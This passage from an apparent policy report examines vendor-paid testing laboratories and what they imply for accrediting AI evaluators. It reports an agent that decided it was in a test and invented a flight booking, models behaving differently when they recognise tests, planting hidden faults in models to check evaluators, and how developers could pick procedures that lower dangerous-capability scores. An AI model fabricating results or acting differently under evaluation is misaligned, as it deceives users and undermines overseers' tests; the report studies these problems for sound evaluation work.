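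Ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, either because the agency could expect a higher fee or because the issuer had weaker credit and more to gain from a better rating. For the average bond in the sample, the higher rating lowered the issuer's interest costs by about $51,000 a year in 1974.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that payment by issuers inflated S&P's ratings. But the ratings may have been higher because companies share more private information with an agency they have hired. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) tested this explanation against the companies' later performance. Higher ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted greater future profits. Compared with investor-paid agencies, they also became more accurate and timely at predicting default. S&P's higher ratings may therefore have been better informed rather than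 inflated.

The rise in ratings was concentrated among weaker companies. This fits inflation, but private information may also be most valuable when a company's public record looks doubtful. Later defaults and profits are more direct evidence of whether a rating was right, and by that measure the issuer-paid agencies did well. Better information may have improved most ratings while the conflict of interest inflated some. Jiang and colleagues cite two other papers that found results consistent with theirs in more recent ratings of mortgage-backed securities.

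The older, investor-paid ratings may also have been biased. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an experiment in which participants' ratings favoured their investor clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors. S&P's low ratings before 1974 could therefore have been too low, and a rise from that level would not necessarily mean that later ratings were inflated.

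The bond evidence is relevant to AI evaluation mainly because of the information argument. An AI developer may well give an evaluator it hires better access to models and staff than it would give one it had not hired. If a reform moved payment elsewhere, it would be better to require that access by law than to assume it would continue. But S&P's change does not separate the effect of payment from the effect of choice, since issuers had not been its customers under the old model.

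### Certified security products

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, is the market most like the CMVP. Vendors pay accredited laboratories to evaluate their products, and national authorities issue the certificates. The sec-certs project, which also tracks the CMVP, has linked these certificates to flaws discovered in the products.

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) collected 5,356 certificates covering about 25 years. Software matched product names to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database and linked 362 certificates to at least one vulnerability. In a check of 100 certificates, 89 per cent of the software's matches were correct. About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The other 41 per cent were already public on the certification date, though a vendor may have patched them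 without changing the product's version number.

The scheme has several assurance levels, and a higher level normally means closer scrutiny. If that scrutiny works, products with higher levels should have fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. Assurance level had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities (−0.02), but its correlation with their average severity was −0.28, so products with higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities.

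Janovsky and colleagues also examined nine individual requirements, such as test coverage and vulnerability assessment. For six of them, stricter versions were associated with less severe vulnerabilities, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.35. The correlations with the number of vulnerabilities were all weaker than 0.1. The paper's conclusion that stricter requirements are associated with fewer vulnerabilities is therefore technically true of most requirements, but the difference is too small to matter much to a buyer.

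These correlations could easily have other causes. A popular operating system attracts far more researchers than an obscure firewall, so it will have more known flaws even if it is better built. Products at high levels may be simpler, or belong to types whose flaws are usually less severe. Janovsky and colleagues left smartcards out of this analysis because their makers rarely report flaws through the public database.

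The vendor can also make a pass easier without the laboratory's help by leaving risky parts of the product out of the evaluation. The certificate for one network camera assumed that attackers could not connect anything to its local network, so the laboratory probably did not test the network interface. Similarly, an AI developer could get a clean report from an honest evaluator by excluding certain model abilities from the evaluation.

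Janovsky and colleagues write that laboratories have a conflict of interest because vendors pay them, which gives them an incentive to certify products that should fail. They note that Cohney and others had earlier given this as one reason for NIST's move away from independent test laboratories. The CMVP still relied on those laboratories in 2026. Janovsky and colleagues' statistics do not test the argument about incentives, because they do not compare laboratories with one another or vendor-paid laboratories with others.

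Their software extracts laboratories' names from the certification documents, so someone could attempt the comparison. A simple ranking by later vulnerabilities would be unfair to laboratories that test popular or complex products. A fairer method would be to compare similar products from the same vendor at different laboratories, as Zoorob did with growers, but 362 affected certificates would leave very few for each laboratory. The laboratories also keep their test steps and results confidential, and the same laboratory usually handles a product's later re-evaluations, so a second laboratory's result is rarely available for comparison.

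## Products that passed accredited testing and later failed

Researchers who study an individual failure take the product apart and read the documents behind its certificate, so they can sometimes explain how a flawed product was certified. This is rarely possible from large data sets.

A faulty product may pass for three main reasons: the tester is lenient, the tester lacks skill, or the standard has a gap. With such a gap, even a good tester who follows every instruction can miss the fault. Only leniency comes from the conflict of interest, so changing who chooses and pays the tester would do little about lack of skill or gaps in the standard.

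When a product passes testing and later fails, a gap in the standard is the easiest explanation to establish, because anyone can check whether a requirement covered the fault. If a requirement did cover it, distinguishing a lenient laboratory from an unskilled one takes evidence that outsiders seldom get, such as internal messages or signs that the laboratory treated other clients more strictly.

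### The fixed key in Fortinet's firewalls

Fortinet makes firewalls that also run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt an organisation's traffic as it crosses the internet. *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations* (Cohney, Green and Heninger, 2018) showed that an eavesdropper could decrypt VPN traffic from devices running FortiOS 4, a version of Fortinet's operating system that the CMVP had validated.

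The fault was in how the devices produced random numbers for their encryption keys. They used a design called ANSI X9.31, which repeatedly encrypts the current time. Let E mean encryption under a secret key K, T the time, V the generator's internal state, and ⊕ a reversible way of combining two strings of bits. Each round computes

I = E(T)

R = E(I ⊕ V)

new V = E(R ⊕ I)

and R is the random output. V changes every round, but K never does. Someone who knows K and sees one output can guess the time, decrypt R to recover V, and calculate the outputs that follow. A second output confirms the guess.

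VPN devices send some random numbers unencrypted when they set up a connection, and FortiOS generated the connection's secret immediately afterwards. Cohney and colleagues reverse-engineered two copies of FortiOS 4 and found that both used the same key, K, which was an example value that NIST had published for testing random number generators. With K and the unencrypted numbers, they could usually recover the generator's state in under a second. Their scan of the internet found more than 25,000 devices on which this worked. They decrypted only connections they had made themselves.

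Testing a device from the outside could not have revealed the problem, because the numbers look random to anyone who doesn't know the key K. A test against known answers would also have missed it, because a generator with a fixed key still computes the correct output for each test input.

NIST's description of the generator did not say how to create its key, K. It required only that the key be the right length and reserved for this generator, even though cryptographers had warned in 1998 that the design fails if K leaks. NIST published better designs in 2006, yet 47 per cent of the generator certificates issued between 2008 and 2016 were for the old design. John Kelsey, who co-wrote the 1998 warning and later joined NIST, told Cohney and colleagues he was surprised to learn in 2016 that products still used it.

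But laboratories had a chance to catch the problem in the security policy each vendor must publish, which describes how its module handles keys. Cohney and colleagues read these policies for 288 vendors whose products used the old generator. For 127 vendors, the policies did not mention where K came from. Another 149 described an acceptable method, and 12 indicated a fixed key. One of the 12 said the key was "hard-coded in the module", and Cisco's said it was "statically stored in the code".

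The count of 12 is uncertain because Cohney and colleagues confirmed the flaw only in Fortinet's product. Cisco could no longer find its source code, and BeCrypt said its only fixed key was for self-tests. Another vendor kept the key in tamper-protected memory, which would make an attack much harder if each device had its own key. Fortinet wrote in its policy, more vaguely than most vendors, that the key was "generated external to the module", and a laboratory should have asked where.

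The researchers' website, *The DUHK Attack*, calls the flaw a historical failure of the federal standardisation process. Their paper adds that laboratories should have noticed policies that documented a known vulnerability, and that missing them shows systemic problems with laboratory testing. NIST mentioned three such problems to the researchers: vendors pay the laboratories, some laboratory staff lack skill, and the workload is heavy.

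That admission about the conflict of interest is notable, but it came in private correspondence and does not establish that any laboratory was lenient with Fortinet. The program's government reviewers, who do not work for vendors, accepted the same policies, so a laboratory could also have overlooked the words "hard-coded" without wanting to please its client. The main cause was probably the gap in the standard, followed by inattention or lack of skill.

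CMVP certificates name the laboratory, so it would be fairly easy to look up who tested the 12 vendors' products. If a few laboratories had passed nearly all of them while others consistently required a safe key, the laboratories would deserve more of the blame.

Green (2017), in *Attack of the week*, a blog post about the flaw, calls government encryption certificates "largely worthless". Green asks what value laboratories add if they miss a flaw that is nearly twenty years old. A reader replied that the program at least stops vendors from selling ciphers they invented. That seems right, and we can't tell from one missed flaw how many others the laboratories caught.

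Fortinet's next version, FortiOS 5, used a newer generator that NIST recommended, but it had a different weakness. In *Pseudorandom Black Swans*, Cohney, Kwong and colleagues attacked it by watching which parts of a processor's fast memory the encryption code used, a pattern that depends on the secret key. The attacker needs to run code on the victim's machine, so this attack is less alarming than one that reads traffic from a distance. The researchers also broke a widely used validated module from the OpenSSL project, which took about 30 minutes of computing once they had recovered the generator's state.

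Cryptographers had known about this kind of leak for more than a decade, but NIST's standard for the generators did not cover it. A laboratory could therefore have done everything the standard required and passed both products. OpenSSL replied that it does not try to protect against such attacks.

### Whether NIST moved away from independent laboratories

Cohney and colleagues wrote in the Fortinet paper that NIST was switching to automated validation to deal with the problems it had mentioned, and that it wanted vendors to take full responsibility for the security of their products. Janovsky and colleagues described this, not quite accurately, as NIST moving away from independent laboratories.

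NIST planned to let some vendors do their own testing. In *Automation of the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, Vassilev, Celi and colleagues (2021) described a system in which a vendor could get NVLAP accreditation, test its own modules and send the results directly to NIST, beginning with software at the lowest security level. But they also wrote that "the existing third-party processes will continue", so vendors would have gained a second route to a certificate alongside laboratory testing.

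By 2026 the emphasis had shifted back to laboratories. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026), a status report covering work up to September 2024, refers to testing by "NVLAP-accredited organizations", which could include vendors. The draft guide that Celi and colleagues published under the same title in April 2026 says that modules undergo third-party testing by accredited laboratories, and defines the project's scope as helping an accredited laboratory make a full submission. The claim that NIST was abandoning independent laboratories had some basis in the 2021 plan, but it is therefore wrong about what happened.

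Self-testing would also have been a poor remedy for a conflict of interest, because a vendor testing its own module has the whole sale at stake, while a laboratory might lose only a client. The plan makes more sense alongside the proposal to hold vendors fully responsible, since penalties might deter them from hiding faults.

Automation is better suited to the other problems NIST mentioned, skill and workload. In the new system, a server takes a description of the module and returns a list of all the evidence the laboratory must supply. This would help testers remember every requirement. It would not have caught Fortinet's fixed key unless someone had first added a question about where the key came from, which every laboratory would then have to answer.

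### A tester's view of Common Criteria

*SoK* (Patel, 2026) sorts the recurring failures of Common Criteria, a scheme like CMVP for certifying IT products, into nine classes. Patel draws on published certification documents and on experience testing network and server products at an accredited US laboratory between 2019 and 2021.

The table gives an example of each class. Its last column sorts them by cause, which is a judgment based on Patel's descriptions.

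| Class of failure | Example | Main source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The vendor leaves login security outside the tested part of the product | Standard allows it |
| Required features | The product has no local storage for its security log | Vendor; testing catches it |
| Claims and behaviour | The vendor claims twelve encryption options and the device offers nine | Vendor; testing catches it |
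| Evidence | A recording shows that a login failed, but not why | Vendor and laboratory |
| Cryptography | A chip supplier will not explain its source of randomness | Vendor and supplier; testing stalls |
| Test coverage | Testers examine a device closely as a server, but barely as a client | Standard and product design |
| Vulnerability search | Testers look mainly for publicly known flaws | Standard; possibly leniency |
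| Instructions | A certified setting disappears when the device restarts | Vendor |
| Ageing | A security patch turns the product into an uncertified version | Standard |

The laboratory caught several of these failures, as it is supposed to. When a tester finds nine encryption options where the vendor claimed twelve, the vendor has to correct the product or the claim.

The failures of scope and coverage are more troubling because the certificate remains valid but means less than a buyer would think. Some requirements concern what a device does when a part fails, such as refusing to start after a failed self-test. Testers often cannot make the part fail from outside, so they test a special version of the software built by the vendor for the purpose. They also check requirements one at a time, so they may not discover that two features are unsafe together. Patel does not attribute any of these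 failures to lazy testing, and thinks vendor deceit explains few of them.

Patel thinks commercial pressure mainly affects the search for vulnerabilities. The standard specifies exactly how to check an encryption option, but it cannot specify how to find an unknown flaw, so the depth of the search depends on the testers' skill, curiosity and remaining time. Patel argues that this discretion "feels commercial gravity" if the vendor chose the laboratory.

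The argument is plausible and applies to AI evaluation, where much of the work is an open-ended search for dangerous behaviour, but the paper is weak evidence for it. Patel says this class is the furthest from the author's own hands-on work and cites earlier critics for the point about vendors choosing laboratories. The paper also covers only one person's experience at one laboratory, under rules that forbid discussing clients, and does not estimate how common each failure is.

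Patel gives the example of a certified terminal for entering card PINs, which researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal wire. Patel says nobody had thought of such a cheap attack, but the terminal would also have passed if the laboratory had preferred not to look for one.

### Infineon's chips and about 80 evaluations

The German company Infineon makes security chips for products such as passports and the hardware keys people use to log in to accounts. In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab disclosed a flaw, which he called EUCLEAK, in Infineon's cryptographic software. He found that it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

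The flaw affected a common method of digital signature, ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a random number k that nobody else may learn. It then computes

s = (h + r × d) / k,

where d is the permanent secret key, h is calculated from the message, and r and s make up the signature. All the arithmetic is modulo a large public number. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation to find the secret key:

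d = (s × k − h) / r.

Infineon's software divided by k using a procedure whose running time depended on the numbers involved. Roche held a probe near the chip, measured its electromagnetic signals for a few minutes, and worked out k from the timing. An attacker would have to get hold of the device and open it, and would need expensive equipment and considerable expertise. Most owners of a login key are still much safer using it than relying on a password alone.

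The testers missed this flaw even though the standard called for the right kind of search. At the highest Common Criteria levels, testers must judge whether a chip can resist a highly capable attacker, and leaks through timing and electromagnetic signals are a standard concern for such chips. Cryptographers had also long recommended procedures that always take the same time.

A shared blind spot seems more likely than leniency, which would have had to persist for 14 years in one of the most technically demanding parts of the certification business and go unnoticed by the national authorities that reviewed the reports. Infineon reused its cryptographic software in one chip after another, and the same laboratory usually handles a product's re-evaluation. Testers who had accepted the code before had less reason to look at it afresh. The figure of 80 therefore probably overstates the number of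 independent attempts to find the flaw.

This blind spot may still be related to vendors choosing their testers. A vendor that returns to a familiar laboratory saves time and money because the staff already know its chips, but they are also likely to repeat their earlier assumptions. Rotating laboratories might have helped here even if every tester was honest.

Infineon chips had failed this way before. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a weakness in how some of the company's chips generated another type of key. Patel notes that those chips had also been rated resistant to capable attackers in high-level evaluations. Outside specialists found both flaws by spending a long time on one narrow part of a product. A laboratory with a fixed fee and a long list of requirements can seldom do this.

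### Voting machines and the laboratory Ciber

In January 2007 the *New York Times* reported that federal officials had barred Ciber, a laboratory that had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems, from approving new machines. They had found that Ciber was not following its own quality-control procedures and could not document that it had carried out all the required tests.

It would be easy to count this as a failure of NVLAP accreditation, but NVLAP had not accredited the laboratory for that earlier work. Three arrangements followed one another:

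| Period | Who approved laboratories for voting machines |
|---|---|
| Until 2006 | The National Association of State Election Directors, a body of state officials |
| 2006 to early 2007 | The federal Election Assistance Commission (EAC), under a temporary program for laboratories the association had already approved |
| From February 2007 | The EAC, after NVLAP had assessed the laboratory and NIST had recommended it |

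The last arrangement comes from section 231 of the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which requires NIST to evaluate laboratories and propose a list. The EAC decides which laboratories to accredit and must publish an explanation if it accredits one that is not on the list. In January 2007 NIST recommended its first two laboratories, iBeta and SysTest, but not Ciber. The EAC accredited both the next month.

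In the summer of 2006, the EAC declined to accredit Ciber, which had applied under its temporary program. The public learned of this only from the newspaper report, after the November elections. New scrutiny by an accreditor had exposed a laboratory that the old system had trusted for years. This supports serious accreditation, but not keeping its results secret.

Officials found problems with Ciber's procedures and documentation, but their findings do not establish why its records were inadequate. Manufacturers chose and paid Ciber, which gave it a motive for leniency. A laboratory that skipped tests to please vendors would have gaps in its records, but so would one that skipped them to save money or one that kept poor files.

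For a review later that year, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, hired teams of computer scientists through the University of California to study voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia that were already certified for use in the state. The teams had the source code, and some tried to break into the machines. They found serious weaknesses in all three systems, including ways for malicious software to spread from one machine to others. In August 2007 Bowen withdrew the systems' approval and allowed them back only under stricter conditions.

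The manufacturers objected that the teams had worked without the guards, seals and procedures of a real election. This is a fair criticism of any claim that a real attack would have succeeded. It is less persuasive as a defence of the earlier testing, because those safeguards would not have removed the weaknesses in the machines.

The federal standards deserve much of the blame. They mainly covered whether machines counted accurately and worked reliably. They did not require laboratories to attack the machines as California's teams did, so a machine could meet nearly all the requirements and still be easy to tamper with.

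At least one fault, however, broke an explicit rule. The 2002 standards banned interpreted code, which a machine reads and carries out as it runs, because someone could change it after testing. Laboratories had passed some Diebold machines that ran such code from removable memory cards. Since the standards covered this fault, the laboratories must have been careless, unskilled or lenient, but the public evidence does not show which.

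NVLAP's involvement made suspension a real possibility. In October 2008 it suspended SysTest, one of the first two laboratories NIST had recommended, over poorly documented test methods and unqualified staff, both of which were again problems of competence. The EAC then suspended the laboratory too, and restored its accreditation in 2009. Accreditation had not prevented these problems from arising within two years, but the accreditor found them and acted.

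The reforms changed who accredited the laboratories and gave a federal agency the final decision on each machine, but manufacturers still chose and paid their testers. In 2007, Representative Rush Holt introduced a House bill that would have had the EAC choose the laboratory and pay it from an account that manufacturers funded. The bill did not become law, so the voting-machine market cannot show whether independent selection improves results.

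### How much a known failure can prove

These cases are a poor guide to how often accredited testing fails, because its failures are more likely to be made public than its successes. Researchers publish when they break a certified product, but have little reason to write about one they failed to break. Laboratories cannot publicise the faults they persuade clients to fix.

The known failures may also understate how many certified products are flawed. Fortinet's flaw was found because a student read hundreds of public documents and the researchers then reverse-engineered the software. Few certified products get that much scrutiny, so many flaws presumably remain undiscovered.

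Even a public flaw may reveal little about the tester's motives. Suppose that one laboratory in five is lenient and that lenient laboratories miss a particular fault 90 per cent of the time. The table shows the probability that a laboratory that missed the fault was lenient.

| How often honest laboratories miss the fault | Chance that a laboratory which missed it was lenient |
|---|---|
| 90% | 20% |
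| 60% | 27% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 10% | 69% |

A missed fault is evidence of leniency only if honest laboratories would miss it less often than lenient ones. Infineon's fault may have been so hard to find that both would miss it equally often. Missing an easy fault is more suspicious, but honest laboratories can also do so through lack of skill. In a market with many poor testers, even an obvious oversight is therefore weak evidence of leniency.

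These cases show that accredited, vendor-paid testing can miss serious faults. The Fortinet and voting-machine cases point at least as much to weak standards as to the conflict of interest. A laboratory's leniency could still have contributed to any of the failures without appearing in the public record. Stronger evidence of leniency would come from comparing how one laboratory treats different clients, as the Gujarat experiment did with audit firms working under two sets of rules. An accreditor could also look for leniency in a laboratory's messages and raw test logs. None of the cases here includes such a comparison or such records.

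## Whether testing laboratories can agree on results about AI models

A vendor gains more from choosing its own testing laboratory when competent laboratories' results differ more. Accreditors have several ways to measure and limit such differences among ordinary laboratories, but these methods are much harder to apply to an AI model than to a water sample or an encryption algorithm.

### How accreditors check competence

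Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must have evidence that its methods measure the right thing accurately enough for their purpose, which is called validation. It must also estimate the uncertainty of its results. A cannabis laboratory might report 20 per cent THC, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points, so readers know that another laboratory's 21 per cent does not contradict it.

The most direct check is a proficiency test. An organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares each result with an accepted value. The usual score is

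z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) / standard deviation allowed for the test.

By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory that scores above 3 or below −3 has to find out what went wrong. If the accepted value is 20 per cent THC and the allowed standard deviation is 1 percentage point, a laboratory that reports 23.5 per cent scores 3.5 and fails.

Proficiency tests mainly measure a laboratory's skill, because no client has a stake in the result. California's cannabis laboratories had to take them, and the regulator still accused several of inflating potency results for clients.

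Cryptography is unusually well suited to testing by accredited laboratories because algorithm tests have known answers and CMVP testers follow a written procedure for everything else. Two laboratories therefore at least check for the same things.

For a comparable test of a frontier model, laboratories would need an identical model, a common procedure and an accepted value for the result. Supplying an identical model is easy if its weights, the numbers that define it, are public, or if its developer agrees to keep one version unchanged. Establishing an accepted value is harder, because nobody knows the full extent of what a model can do. A test records only what the model did with particular prompts, tools and time. A model that fails to write a working cyberattack may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right way to ask.

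Chemists sometimes add a known amount of a contaminant to a clean sample so that there is a right answer to compare laboratories' results with. Similarly, an organiser could train a model to have a hidden fault, such as leaking passwords whenever a certain phrase appears, and see which evaluators find it. However, a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

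### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI safety institutes have begun to run tests together. Their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), dates from November 2024 and has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

In a modest first exercise in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in fourteen languages. The aim was to learn how to test jointly. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* acknowledges that some of the tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart. In a second exercise, which compared languages, reviewers had detailed guides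 but still found room for interpretation within a single language, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages*.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore's institute ran the main tests for everyone, so the tests cannot show whether different institutes would have obtained different scores, but they do show how much the scores depend on who marks the results.

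Human reviewers and two "judge" models decided whether each agent had behaved safely. One judge's verdicts differed from the humans' on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23 to 41 per cent. The judges' verdicts were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, humans failed it for partly complying, but some judges passed it because it had not finished the task. The human reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other.

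*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a proficiency test. The Singaporean and Korean institutes together designed 12 office and personal tasks, such as welcoming new employees without emailing them their predecessors' passwords. Each institute built its own testing system and ran each task ten times with the same three models. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and safely.

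| Tasks | Model | Singapore's system | Korea's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within five percentage points of each other, which is good agreement for separately built systems. In the other pair, they differ by 23 points. If the two systems were equivalent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 1 per cent of the time in any one pair, and about 6 per cent of the time in at least one of six pairs. The gap therefore probably reflects a real difference between the systems, but it could be due to chance.

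Model B handled data safely in nearly every run of Singapore's tasks on both systems, so the gap came from whether it did the work correctly. It met 91 per cent of the individual criteria for correctness on Singapore's system and 86 per cent on Korea's. But a run counted as fully correct only if it met every criterion, and the share of fully correct runs differed by 23 points, compared with 6 points for individual criteria. An evaluator could honestly report either figure as the main result.

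The institutes also got different results for which model performed best. Across all 12 tasks, Model B met the most correctness criteria on Singapore's system, and Model A did on Korea's. Both institutes used the same criteria and judge model, but they differed in which tools they gave the agents, how a simulated user talked to the agents and when a run had to stop. Baek and colleagues did not investigate which of these differences affected the results.

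An agent can also look safe because it fails at its task. An agent that never sends an email cannot leak a password in it, so the institutes marked safety criteria "not applicable" in such cases and left them out of the safety score. For Model C on Korea's tasks, this removed 19 per cent of the safety criteria on Korea's system but only 2.5 per cent on Singapore's.

Scoring was more consistent than in the third exercise. The institutes asked narrow factual questions, such as whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software) rather than "sensitive information". Humans who checked a tenth of the runs agreed with the judge on 99.3 per cent of criteria in Singapore and 95.6 per cent in Korea. Written test steps serve much the same purpose in the CMVP, but they work less well for faults that nobody thought to list.

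### How the settings change the score

The third exercise also tested hacking ability. Institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two models with public weights, called E and F, on puzzles in which the agent must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string. The easier set, Intercode, had 79 puzzles, and the harder one, Cybench, had 40.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made a large difference to one model. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on the easier set by about 39 per cent. Model F changed little, perhaps because its other settings already limited randomness. (The report's closing list of findings has the two models the wrong way round.)

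A larger computing budget improved results up to a point. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually limit how many a model may use. The success rate on the harder set barely reached 5 per cent with 150,000 tokens, but Model E solved about 10 per cent with 2.5 million, so a tester who stopped at the lower limit would have missed roughly half of what it could solve. Doubling the larger budget added almost nothing, though Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models might make better use of the extra tokens.

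Changing the prompts had no significant overall effect. Neither did removing a single tool, because the agents worked around its absence, for example by running Python from the command line when they had no Python tool. But without that tool, Model F used 120 times as many tokens on the easier set, so a tight token limit might well have lowered its score.

Some failures were the testers' fault. A keyword search found signs of trouble in the test environment, such as missing files, in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts on the easier set and 13 per cent of Model E's. The instructions for one puzzle misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Errors like these lower a model's score, so a developer that wants a low score for dangerous abilities has no reason to complain about them.

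### Models that notice the test

Unlike a water sample, a model may behave differently from one laboratory to another. In the third exercise, reviewers found at least seven English-language cases in which an agent seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated. One agent agreed to invent a false identity for a government form and described the work as an exercise.

Baek and colleagues found this only in a flight-booking task. When the booking site would not open, one agent wrote that it was in a "demo/test environment", made up a reservation and added the flights to the user's calendar. It is hard to say whether the agent would have done the same to a real customer, who would have arrived at the airport without a ticket.

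These counts include only agents that mentioned the test, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. A model that recognises a test might take more risks because nothing is at stake, or behave better because its training rewarded good behaviour in similar tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars emitted less during emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to recognise the tests. Two evaluators whose simulations differ in realism could therefore get different results from the same model, and a developer might prefer the evaluator whose tests bring out its model's best behaviour.

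### Two competent evaluators, opposite verdicts

Models E and F each had mixed results on about half of the puzzles in the easier hacking set, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. An evaluator's verdict can therefore depend on how many attempts it allows.

Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous if it can solve at least 40 per cent of a set of 40 hacking tasks. A particular model has a 90 per cent chance of solving each of 8 tasks on each attempt, a 15 per cent chance of solving each of another 16, and no chance of solving the remaining 16. One evaluator allows a single attempt at each task. Another allows ten and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

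| Attempts per task | Expected tasks solved | Share of the 40 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 24% | Not dangerous |
| 3 | 14.2 | 35% | Not dangerous |
| 5 | 16.9 | 42% | Dangerous |
| 10 | 20.9 | 52% | Dangerous |

Both evaluators can state their uncertainty correctly and still disagree. If each repeated its test many times, nearly all its results would fall within about 8 points of its average, and neither evaluator's results would reach the 40 per cent line. The evaluators disagree because they used different procedures, and the 8-point range covers only chance variation within a single procedure.

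Either procedure could be right, depending on whom the test is meant to represent. A single attempt fairly represents someone who asks once and relies on the answer, while ten attempts better represent an attacker who can see immediately whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't.

A developer eager to release a model would hire the evaluator that allows fewer attempts, which would probably also charge less. This could happen without anyone lying or applying pressure. The developer could easily choose such an evaluator in advance, because an evaluator's usual number of attempts is much more predictable than its random errors. A proficiency test might not expose the problem unless its organiser had first settled how many attempts to allow.

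Prescribing every setting would close this gap but could make the tests worse. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guidance for outside evaluators, recommends always scoring answers the same way. It allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

A better rule might require testing with a generous budget and publishing the results for every smaller one. Seah and colleagues did something similar with tokens. They ran long tests, recorded how many tokens each success took, and calculated what the results would have been under a stricter limit. A reader worried about persistent attackers could then use the results for a large budget instead of a figure that describes casual users.

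### Singapore's accreditation programme

Singapore has nevertheless begun accrediting AI testers. It announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) in May 2026, as EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported, and launched it on 14 October with five accredited firms: PwC Singapore, Resaro, Vulcan, AIDX Tech and Knovel Engineering. The programme belongs to the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

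It accredits firms that test applications built with generative AI, such as a company's customer-service chatbot, but it does not accredit anyone to evaluate the underlying frontier models for dangerous abilities. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that even within this field each firm is recognized only for specific kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

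AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria for accreditation. Assessors check each testing service a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. They also consider the firm's track record and commitment to doing business in Singapore, its finances, its capacity to do the work, and whether its declared business matches its abilities. Accreditation lasts 12 months.

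The foundation does not charge firms to apply for or hold accreditation. Companies that want a test choose an accredited firm and presumably pay it, as in the CMVP, and the foundation may introduce them to one. The programme lacks one of the CMVP's main safeguards, a government office that reviews the firm's report and decides whether to certify the product.

The published criteria do not address impartiality, which ISO/IEC 17025 requires. They also do not mention proficiency tests, but the foundation could easily add one by giving all five firms the same chatbot and comparing their findings.

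The guidance is also very new. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reported that IMDA released its starter kit for testing agents on the same day it named the five firms, so assessors can have had little experience judging firms against it.

Other schemes cover related work. CREST, a membership body for security-testing companies, has a standard for firms that test the security of AI systems, including the data and tools around a model, according to SecurityBrief. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) announced a scheme to accredit bodies that certify how organisations manage AI, and the British accreditor UKAS has been developing one too. A management certificate covers a company's policies and processes, not how a model performed in a test.

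### Accrediting testers before the methods settle

The main argument for starting accreditation now is that companies are already hiring AI testers and have little way of telling good ones from bad. Much of what an accreditor can check does not depend on settled methods. Any competent firm should record its prompts and settings, check that its tasks are solvable, and have people read a sample of the transcripts. A firm that did this would have caught the misnamed file. An examination like the one for CMVP testers could cover statistics and common mistakes. A list of accredited firms would also make proficiency tests easier to organise, and those tests might help to settle the methods.

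People may mistake accreditation for a promise about the results. The AI Verify Foundation states that its programme does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that an assessment does not cover later changes to the system or risks that emerge afterwards. Buyers may not read this, just as clients of California Ag Labs may not have noticed the gaps in its certificate.

Early accreditation may also favour the tests that are easiest to standardise. The guidance from NAAIMES covers automatically graded tests that use existing sets of questions. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, and the interpretation of results. It also leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other documents, although UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the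 network will turn to agents next. A firm could excel at everything in the guidance without having shown that it can do the evaluations that matter most when a developer decides whether to release a frontier model.

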